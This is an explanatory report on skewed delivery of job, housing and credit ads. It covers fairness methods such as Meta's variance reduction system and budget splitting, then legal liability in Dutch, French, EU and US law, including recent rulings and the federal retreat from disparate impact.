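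Baumann and colleagues (2024) studied this problem by simulating simplified ad markets. According to Imana and colleagues, Baumann's team found that fairness rules can lead to leveling down unless the rules also prevent the total number of impressions from falling, or the platform explicitly shares the cost. Corpus and Koenecke cite the same work for the point that if two groups respond to an ad at different rates, equal delivery reduces the number of responses even when the platform's predictions are perfect. The haulage firm, for example, would still lose 60 clicks by showing its job ad equally to men and women, even if total impressions did not fall.

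In 2019 Celis and colleagues proposed changing the auction itself by adding constraints that balance exposure between groups. Such a rule could shift the cost. In the earlier example, the housing ad is worth 0.25 for a woman and its best rival is worth 0.30. The platform could add 0.06 to the housing ad's value whenever women have seen too little of it, so that it would win with 0.31. If the platform charged the advertiser no more than its original bid justified, the platform would bear the cost, because it would give up the higher payment it could have collected from the rival.

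VRS works more like a proposal by Nasr and Tschantz in 2020, which adjusts advertisers' bids without changing the auction. This is easier to add to an existing system, but the advertiser tends to pay for it. Peysakhovich and colleagues warned in 2023 that fairness constraints can discourage advertisers from taking part. That could harm the people the constraints are meant to help, since they won't see housing ads from landlords who stop advertising. Imana and colleagues suggest that Meta could share the cost with advertisers by changing how it calculates an opportunity ad's total value or how it uses that value to set prices.

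### Splitting the budget

Splitting the budget is simpler. The advertiser replaces one campaign with several, each aimed at one group and with its own budget, so the platform can't spend one group's money on another. Imana and colleagues compared this with VRS, using the same six ads. For each test, they ran four $5 campaigns, one each for Black men, Black women, white men and white women, and a single $20 campaign with VRS aimed at all four groups.

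In the great majority of the 36 comparisons, the budget split reached more people from each group at a lower cost per person. This is strong evidence that VRS wastes some of the advertiser's money, because a cruder method reached more Black people, white people, men and women with the same budget. The experiment doesn't show where this waste occurs. The researchers also caution that equal budgets don't guarantee equal impressions, as the last row of the table above shows.

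Most advertisers of jobs or homes couldn't do this themselves, because platforms don't let US advertisers target such ads by sex or race. The researchers could because they used other kinds of ad and had voter records. Imana and colleagues propose that Meta split the budgets for advertisers, using the information on sex and race that it already uses for VRS. Meta already offers tools that automatically divide a budget between campaigns.

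Such a system would be easier to explain than VRS, but it would use race more openly, which could make it harder to defend against a claim of direct discrimination. It would also be harder to manage with more traits, since two sexes, four racial groups and five age bands would require 40 campaigns, each with a small part of the budget.

### A budget split with missing data

Corpus and Koenecke tried a budget split on the state agency's Google campaign advertising help for small businesses. The agency could target by sex because the ad was for a public service, not for a job, a home or credit. But Google classifies many users' sex as unknown and doesn't let advertisers target those users separately. Aiming one campaign at men and another at women would have excluded these users.

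The researchers got around this by alternating which sex's campaign included users of unknown sex. During some hours, the agency ran one campaign for women and another for men and unknown users. During other hours, it moved the unknown users to the women's campaign. Each sex's campaigns received half of the budget. In separate versions, Google was set to maximise clicks or conversions. The table shows men's share of impressions among users whose sex Google had inferred.

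| Campaigns | Maximising clicks | Maximising conversions |
|---|---|---|
| Original, aimed at everyone | 55.0% | 48.6% |
| Split, one sex plus unknown users | 54.7% | 49.4% |
| Split, one sex only | 52.2% | 52.6% |

When the goal was clicks, the split with unknown users barely changed who saw the ad. Its margin of error (53.3% to 56.1%) includes the original figure. In a campaign as large as the original, this split would have reached about 400 more women, compared with over 4,000 more for the campaigns aimed at one sex only.

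When the goal was conversions, the split with unknown users came closest to reaching men and women equally. The single-sex campaigns turned a slight skew towards women into a larger skew towards men.

The split had more effect on spending. In the campaigns that maximised clicks, men's share of spending fell from 56.3% to 53.2% with unknown users included, and to 49.9% without them. The single-sex campaigns still delivered more impressions to men because women cost about 10% more to reach. The agency would have had to give the women's campaigns about 52% of the budget to get an even audience at those prices. Corpus and Koenecke recommend adjusting the budgets as prices change.

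Narrower targeting also cost more. Cost per thousand impressions was lowest for the original campaigns, higher for the campaigns that included unknown users, and highest for the single-sex campaigns. So a budget split can cost more than ordinary delivery, even though Imana and colleagues found that it can be cheaper than VRS on Meta's platforms.

Corpus and Koenecke conclude that including unknown users is a useful compromise between cost and skew. Their evidence is stronger for the cost than for the skew. The original campaigns ran from April to November 2024 and the split ones in January and February 2025, so the season may explain some of the difference. New campaigns can also be erratic while the platform learns how people respond to them.

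The true sex of the unknown users could also change the results. The researchers simulated several possibilities, and under most of them the split still came closer to an even audience than the original campaign did. The skew towards men was larger when they assumed that 58% of the unknown users were men, which is a marketing company's estimate for Google's users as a whole.

Limits on what an advertiser may pay can hinder all these methods. Google gives nonprofit organisations grants for advertising, but doesn't let them bid more than $2 for a click. Corpus and Koenecke want Google to remove this limit, because it can exclude groups that cost more to reach, even when the organisation is willing to pay more.

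### Who should choose the trade-off?

A public agency that pays more to reach an under-served group will usually reach fewer people overall. In *Popular Support for Balancing Equity and Efficiency in Resource Allocation*, Koenecke and colleagues (2023) asked the public about this trade-off in the context of the Californian food benefit campaign that reached too few Spanish speakers. They found public support for balancing the two goals. That support is a good reason for an agency to accept a smaller audience, since it is spending public money on the public's behalf. It is a weaker reason to make a small landlord or employer pay, and it could equally support making the platform share the cost.

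VRS doesn't give advertisers this choice. They can't set its baseline, and Meta doesn't tell them how VRS changed their bids or what the changes cost. Ebadolahi argues that platforms should keep such costs as low as possible and make them clear to advertisers.

Platforms could also let users turn off relevance predictions for housing, job and credit ads while keeping them for other products, as Imana and colleagues suggest. If a woman did this, the job ads she saw would no longer depend on what the platform expected her to click. But other advertisers could still outbid employers for her attention, and the setting would help only the people who found and used it.

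### After the settlement

Court oversight was due to last until 27 June 2026, according to the Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*. Searches found no public record of whether Meta has kept, changed or abandoned VRS since then, although the court's files may contain one.

The public record was already sparse before that date. Meta had to report on its compliance every four months, but in December 2025 the Department of Justice's *United States v. Meta Platforms* page listed only five reviews, the last of them updated in December 2024. The department had not changed that page since January 2025. In January 2026, the same was true of the page kept by the department's New York prosecutors, *Updates On Meta Platforms, Inc.'s Compliance With Settlement Agreement*. The reviews may have continued without appearing on either page.

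Unless the court extended the settlement, Meta no longer has to meet its targets for housing ads. It never had to meet them for job and credit ads. Outsiders could repeat the paired tests to see whether the housing label still changes who sees an ad, and at what cost.

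## Who answers in law for a biased outcome?

Meta settled the US housing case in 2022 while denying liability, so no court decided whether a platform is liable for uneven ad delivery. In the earlier haulage example, the driver ad went mostly to men although the firm aimed it at both sexes. A woman who never saw the ad could complain about the firm or about the platform. If she had applied and software had ranked her too low, she could also complain about the company that made the software.

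### The employer, the platform and the toolmaker

The employer is responsible if it chose the unequal audience. In 2019 the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) found reasonable cause to believe that seven employers had broken the law by excluding women or older workers from their job ads on Facebook.

An employer can also be responsible for a tool it doesn't understand. The Dutch equality body, the College voor de Rechten van de Mens (Netherlands Institute for Human Rights), tells employers that they answer for even accidental discrimination by the algorithms they use in recruitment. Holding the employer responsible is reasonable when it chose the tool and can stop using it, but harsher on the haulage firm, which chose neutral targeting and can't see the predictions that sent its ad to men.

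The toolmaker's liability is less settled. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression sued Workday, whose software many employers use to screen applications. He said he had applied for more than 100 jobs through it without success. Workday argued that it was not his employer. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let the case continue on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent, because they had allegedly handed it their traditional job of rejecting candidates. In May 2025 the judge also allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join an age claim. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates.

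Employment law applies less easily to an ad platform, which neither hires anyone nor rejects applications. In December 2022, lawyers for Real Women in Trucking, a group of women drivers, relied on it when they asked the EEOC to investigate what they called systemic sex and age discrimination in Facebook's job advertising (Gupta Wessler, *Real Women in Trucking v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, 2022). Other claimants have relied on laws that require businesses to serve customers equally, which treat a user who was not shown the ad as the platform's customer.

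### The Dutch decision

The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights accepted this approach on 18 February 2025. Global Witness and Bureau Clara Wichmann, a Dutch women's rights group, had asked whether Meta Platforms Ireland, which runs Facebook in Europe, discriminated indirectly by sex and age when it showed job ads to Dutch users. According to Prakken d'Oliveira's *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in*, a statement by the claimants' lawyers, the Institute treated showing job ads on Facebook as a "service" under Dutch equal treatment law. Meta therefore had its own duty not to discriminate, whatever the employers had done.

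The evidence came from ads that Global Witness ran for real vacancies. Bureau Clara Wichmann's lawyer Berty Bannor said in Anadolu Ajansı's *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi* that the group had found the vacancies on the job site Indeed and advertised them with neutral pictures and wording. MediaLaws reports that, across several countries, men made up 90.9% of the audience for typically male jobs and women 78.6% of the audience for typically female jobs.

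The Institute held that these results created a presumption of indirect discrimination, which Meta then had to rebut. Meta argued that the Netherlands had no jurisdiction over it. According to Bannor, Meta acknowledged at the hearing that its algorithm used data such as age, interests, location and sex to decide who saw which ad. Meta has said publicly that it doesn't let employers target job ads by sex. Those limits apply in the United States, Canada and more than 40 European countries and territories, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU CSOs file 4 complaints against Meta for alleged gender discrimination*. But limits on advertisers don't answer a complaint about how ads are delivered, which Meta itself decides.

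The Institute found prohibited indirect discrimination on the basis of sex. It reasoned that an algorithm that learns from clicks can promote stereotypes if nobody monitors it, and that Meta had a duty of care to check how far this was happening and counteract it. Meta had not shown that it had done so. The Institute did not find age discrimination, although Bannor said some age groups had seen the ads more than others.

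The duty to monitor may matter more than the finding. Under that duty, a platform can't simply reproduce the patterns in its users' clicks, but it doesn't have to make every job ad reach equal numbers of men and women. Meta would have struggled to argue that such monitoring was impossible, since it was already measuring and adjusting the audiences of housing ads in the United States.

The decision is not legally binding, and the College voor de Rechten van de Mens has argued against making its judgments binding. People who have experienced discrimination often bring cases without a lawyer, and the College fears that employers and companies would respond to binding judgments with more lawyers and procedural objections, leaving complainants worse off. That argument is good for a dispute between a worker and a small employer, but weaker for a complaint against Meta, which had every reason to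 hire lawyers anyway and could lose without having to change anything.

### The French decision

Global Witness and two French groups, Fondation des Femmes and Femmes Ingénieures, complained to France's Défenseur des droits, which ruled against Meta on 10 October 2025.

The Défenseur des droits' *Rapport annuel d'activité 2025* summarises the decision without naming the platform. In the groups' tests, 94% of the people who saw an ad for a job in early childhood care were women, and 85% of those who saw an ad for a pilot's job were men. The Défenseur des droits also cited research showing that algorithms can automate discrimination. It concluded that the results were enough to presume indirect sex discrimination.

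It counted harm to both men and women, because each group was less likely to see ads for jobs done mostly by the other. Women risked a further loss if the jobs they missed were better paid.

HRD's *Regulator rules that Facebook's job ads algorithm is discriminatory* quotes the decision as finding that the system "treats users of the Facebook platform differently because of their gender". That sounds more like direct discrimination, which EU law rarely allows a company to justify. Meta acknowledged in the Dutch case that sex can be among the algorithm's inputs, which also suggests direct discrimination. Both bodies nevertheless classified the discrimination as indirect, so the claimants did not have to prove how the model used sex, and Meta could argue that its method was a necessary way to pursue a legitimate aim.

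Meta said that it disagreed with the decision and was "assessing our options". The Défenseur des droits says in its summary that it "recommended" that the platform take, within three months, whatever measures would guarantee non-discriminatory job ads. Some news reports described this as the regulator giving the company three months to act. That period ended in January 2026. Under the 2011 law that governs the institution, it can follow an ignored recommendation with a formal demand and then a public report, but it can't impose a fine. It can also give its opinion to a court if the complainants sue.

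The groups had filed four complaints, two in each country, according to a CNN report carried by KVIA. They complained to the data protection authorities as well as the equality bodies. Anadolu Ajansı's October 2026 account of the two cases mentions no court order against Meta and no change to how the company delivers job ads in Europe.

### Proving a case without the platform's data

The European claimants won without seeing Meta's code, its predictions or its auction records. Under EU equality law, a claimant has to establish facts from which a court may presume discrimination, and the defendant then has to prove that there was none.

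The EU's Court of Justice developed this rule partly to deal with opaque systems. In the *Danfoss* case of 1989, which the Défenseur des droits (2024) cites in guidance on transparency, a Danish company's pay system was so unclear that women couldn't tell why they earned less. The court held that if a woman showed that women's average pay was lower across a relatively large number of employees, the employer had to prove that the system didn't discriminate. In *Meister* (2012), the court ruled that a job applicant has no automatic right to see the employer's information, but that refusing to disclose any of it can count against the employer.

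*Danfoss* was about pay, but its reasoning also suits ad delivery. Global Witness's ads did not show whether differences in training explained the skew. Under the EU rule, it is largely up to Meta to fill that gap, because only Meta has the data on its users and its model that could show the skew has a harmless cause.

The rule is hard on defendants because a platform can lose if it can't explain its own model, even if it treated no one unfairly. A presumption based on a few ads could also be wrong. Paired ads for jobs with similar qualifications would give courts a more reliable basis for that presumption.

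American claimants bear the burden of proof on the main question throughout the case. They first have to describe the discrimination in enough detail to survive a motion to dismiss, in which the judge assumes their factual claims are true. If they succeed, they can demand documents and testimony from the company. An outside audit therefore has a different role in the United States, where it may help the claimant get access to the data but seldom proves the case.

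### What EU platform law adds

Equality law is usually enforced in response to a complaint. The EU's Digital Services Act instead requires platforms to look for problems themselves, and it bans some practices outright.

Article 26 of the EU's Digital Services Act bans online platforms from showing ads based on profiling that uses the sensitive data specially protected by the General Data Protection Regulation. This data includes ethnicity but not sex or age. The ban could cover a system that withheld housing ads from users it had classified by ethnicity, but it doesn't cover the skew by sex in the Dutch and French cases.

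Articles 34 and 35 are broader, requiring very large platforms to assess their systemic risks, including discrimination, at least once a year and to take reasonable measures against them. These duties explicitly cover recommendation and advertising systems. A platform that ignored the two job ad decisions in its risk assessment would struggle to defend the omission. But the articles set no limit on skew, so a company can describe a risk, take measures that prove too weak, and still comply. The European Commission enforces these duties and can impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

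Private groups can enforce some of the more precise duties. Very large platforms must offer at least one version of each recommendation system that doesn't rely on profiling. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, Meta offered a chronological feed but didn't display it prominently, and switched users back to the profiled feed after they closed the app. The Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued, and on 2 October 2025 the District Court of Amsterdam ruled that Meta had to make the option easier to find and keep. Meta appealed, but changed its interface for Dutch users in January 2026 (DSA Observatory, *Ineffective by design*, 2026).

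The Bits of Freedom case concerned feeds rather than job ads, but it shows that a Dutch court can force Meta to make a change within months, which the equality body had no power to do. Bits of Freedom could rely on a specific rule about a visible feature. A group that sued over a systemic-risk assessment would first have to persuade the court that the law required a particular remedy.

The EU's AI Act divides responsibility more explicitly for high-risk systems, which include those intended to place targeted job ads. The developer must examine the system's data for likely bias, document how the system works and design it so that people can oversee it. An employer that uses the system must follow the instructions, assign competent people to supervise it, monitor its operation and tell applicants that it is in use. An employer that substantially modifies the system can become responsible for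 the developer's duties.

It is debatable whether Meta's delivery system is "intended" to place targeted job ads. Meta could say that it built the system for advertising in general. But it already identifies job ads to restrict their targeting, so it knows that it is using the system for this purpose.

Most of these duties were originally due to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them for recruitment systems, to December 2027 at the latest, partly because the technical standards were late. The Act doesn't create a right to compensation. In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate directive to make it easier for people harmed by AI to prove their case, but withdrew it in 2025 for lack of agreement. Someone who misses out on a job because of a biased system must therefore still rely mainly on equality and data protection law.

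### Section 230 and *Liapes*

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 gives American platforms a defence that European ones lack. Under it, courts may not treat an online service as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. If a landlord writes a discriminatory ad, for example, a website that merely displays it can usually have a lawsuit over it dismissed. The defence doesn't cover content that the service helped to create or develop.

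The dispute is over which side of that line ad delivery falls on. A platform can argue that the employer wrote the ad and that deciding who sees it is a publisher's function. In *Force v. Facebook* (2019), a federal appeals court in New York accepted similar reasoning about Facebook's recommendation of terrorist content. Claimants reply that they object to the platform's own conduct, not to anything in the ad. For example, a platform may break the law by keeping a truck driver vacancy from women, even though the ad itself is lawful.

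In *Liapes v. Facebook* (2023), also known as *Liapes v. Meta*, a California appeals court revived a lawsuit that a trial judge had dismissed. Samantha Liapes, a 48-year-old woman looking for life insurance, said that Facebook had kept insurance ads from her because of her age and sex. She complained about both the tools that let insurers exclude women and older people and Facebook's own delivery algorithm.

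The court first held that Liapes had alleged intentional discrimination, which California's Unruh Civil Rights Act requires. She did not have to show that Facebook disliked women or older people, because she alleged that it used sex and age directly to decide who received the ads. The court then rejected the Section 230 defence. Facebook required users to state their age and sex, designed tools that sorted users by those traits and applied its own algorithm, so the court treated it as a co-developer of the allegedly unlawful content. It relied on a 2008 federal decision against Roommates.com, a site that required people to state their sex and whether they had children, then used the answers to match them with housing.

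*Liapes* is a ruling on allegations, and it doesn't bind courts outside California. Its reasoning is strongest when a platform openly uses sex or age. If a model used only browsing and click data, a claimant would find it harder to show intent under the Unruh Act, and Facebook would have a better argument that its tools were neutral. In 2024 another federal appeals court held in *Anderson v. TikTok* that a platform's algorithmic recommendations can be its own speech, which Section 230 doesn't protect. That reasoning could cover a system that never receives data on anyone's sex, but other federal appeals courts have not generally adopted it.

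### *Equal Rights Center v. Meta*

In a Washington, D.C. lawsuit over ad delivery itself, the Equal Rights Center, a civil rights group, claims that Meta disproportionately shows for-profit college ads to Black users and public university ads to white users. The claim draws on the audit in which researchers paired ads for the two kinds of college. In July 2025 the D.C. Superior Court refused to dismiss the case (Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, *D.C. Court Allows ERC's Lawsuit Against Meta Over Algorithmic Bias to Proceed*, 2025).

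*Equal Rights Center v. Meta is the most important tech case* (Brody, 2025) gives the fullest account of the court's reasoning, though Brody is hardly neutral, since he led the legal team that developed the case. The Equal Rights Center argues that Facebook and Instagram are public accommodations, meaning businesses that must serve everyone without discrimination. It also argues that useful ads are part of what users get in return for using the platforms, so if Black users get worse ads, they get a worse service for the same use. The court held that these allegations, if proved, would amount to both direct and indirect discrimination under the D.C. Human Rights Act.

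The case also rests on consumer protection law. In Washington, a breach of the Human Rights Act is automatically an unfair trade practice. The court also held that Meta might have deceived users by telling them that it picks ads for them as individuals while steering ads by group stereotypes, and by not disclosing this. Brody traces this idea to two cases from 1968, in which the Federal Trade Commission found that landlords had deceived the public by advertising homes without saying that they wouldn't rent to Black tenants.

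The deception claim could succeed even where a court is sceptical of disparate impact, because it depends on what Meta told its users. The claim is also limited for that reason, since a company might fix the deception by describing its system more honestly and keep delivering the same ads to the same people.

According to Brody, Meta argues that it shows people the ads most relevant to them and that any differences even out at scale. He responds with *Henderson v. United States* (1950), in which a railway had set aside fewer dining tables for Black passengers because fewer of them wanted to dine. The Supreme Court held that low average demand did not justify refusing a seat to a particular passenger. This reasoning is close to that in *Manhart*, and it is a strong argument against a system that uses race to predict what someone wants. It is weaker against a system that relies on a person's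 own clicks, because the railway sorted its passengers only by race.

The July ruling didn't find that Meta discriminated. The group still has to prove that the skew is as large in ordinary campaigns as in the researchers' test ads, and that Meta's choices caused it.

### The federal retreat from disparate impact

While these cases continued, federal agencies were giving up disparate impact, the doctrine on which many such claims rest. Executive Order 14281 had required them in April 2025 to make it a low priority. In September 2025 the EEOC decided to close its pending disparate-impact charges, leaving workers to bring their own lawsuits.

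In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which prohibits discrimination by race, colour or national origin in federally funded programmes. The department said the old rules went further than the statute, which the Supreme Court reads as banning only intentional discrimination. It also repeated the executive order's argument that the doctrine pushes organisations towards racial balancing. Civil rights groups answered that few organisations now state a discriminatory motive, so an intent standard leaves many unjustified barriers in place. They also objected that the department had changed a decades-old rule without first asking for public comment. The department relied on an exemption for rules about grants.

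This change affects some advertisers more than it affects Meta. Before it, a university or state agency that receives federal money could have been required to justify an advertising practice that kept information from Black residents. The Justice Department will no longer ask for that justification unless there are signs of intent to discriminate.

In January 2026, the housing department (HUD) proposed deleting its disparate impact rule without replacing it. HUD argues that courts, not agencies, should decide what the Fair Housing Act means, and that the Supreme Court has already described the test in *Inclusive Communities*. Landlords and lenders would have one standard to follow instead of two. Critics such as Lehman fear that tenants would lose protection against neutral-looking policies. Deleting the rule would not legalise those policies, but tenants would lose a detailed guide to proving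 a case, and HUD would have less reason to investigate one.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau went further with credit. In November 2025 it proposed a rule stating that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act doesn't cover disparate impact. Its main argument was that the Act lacks the wording the Supreme Court relied on in *Inclusive Communities*, a phrase in the housing law about making a home "otherwise" unavailable, which focuses on a practice's effects. Defenders of disparate impact claims point to congressional reports from the 1970s that endorsed an effects test, and to the regulators who had applied one since. The Bureau's textual argument is serious, and the Supreme Court has never ruled on it.

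The same proposal addressed advertising directly, stating that encouraging one group to apply for credit does not by itself discourage people who never received the message. On that view, a lender whose ads reached mostly white users would not have broken the ban on discouraging applicants merely because Black users didn't see the ads. The bureau later adopted a rule, which opponents challenged in court in October 2026.

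### What claimants can still use

Because agencies can't repeal statutes, how much of the doctrine survives depends on where each law's ban on disparate impact comes from.

| Law | Where the ban comes from | Position after the agencies' changes |
|---|---|---|
| Title VII (jobs) | The statute itself, since 1991 | Workers can still sue, with little help from the EEOC |
| Fair Housing Act | The Supreme Court's reading of the statute | Tenants and civil rights groups can still sue |
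| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Regulation and lower court decisions | The bureau rejects it, and courts have to decide |
| Title VI (federal funding) | Agencies' regulations | The Justice Department has dropped it |

The loss of agency enforcement matters most under Title VI. The Supreme Court held in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that private parties can't sue to enforce its disparate impact rules, so they can't take over when an agency stops enforcing them. The Justice Department's change didn't remove other federal departments' own Title VI rules.

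In employment and housing, private claimants can in principle take over enforcement from public agencies. But a person who was not shown an ad may not know it, and few people can pay for an audit and years of litigation to find out. Losing public enforcement therefore matters more for ad delivery than for written refusals.

State law fills part of the gap. California's employment regulations have covered automated decision systems since October 2025, and their examples include software that directs job ads to particular groups. Employers must keep the related records for four years, which should help applicants obtain evidence. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI in recruitment or hiring if it has the effect of discriminating, and from using ZIP codes as a proxy for a protected group. Brody also urges state attorneys general to use consumer protection laws.

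The federal government has also begun to oppose state rules of this kind. In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump argued that a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination could force AI models to give false results to avoid differences between groups, and told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. That concern is understandable for a system that answers factual questions, but it applies less well to a job ad, because showing the vacancy to more women requires no false statement. An executive order can't override a state's law by itself, but Section 230 can, because it bars state claims that conflict with it. A new state law would therefore help someone suing a platform only if the court agreed, as in *Liapes*, that delivering the ad was the platform's own act.
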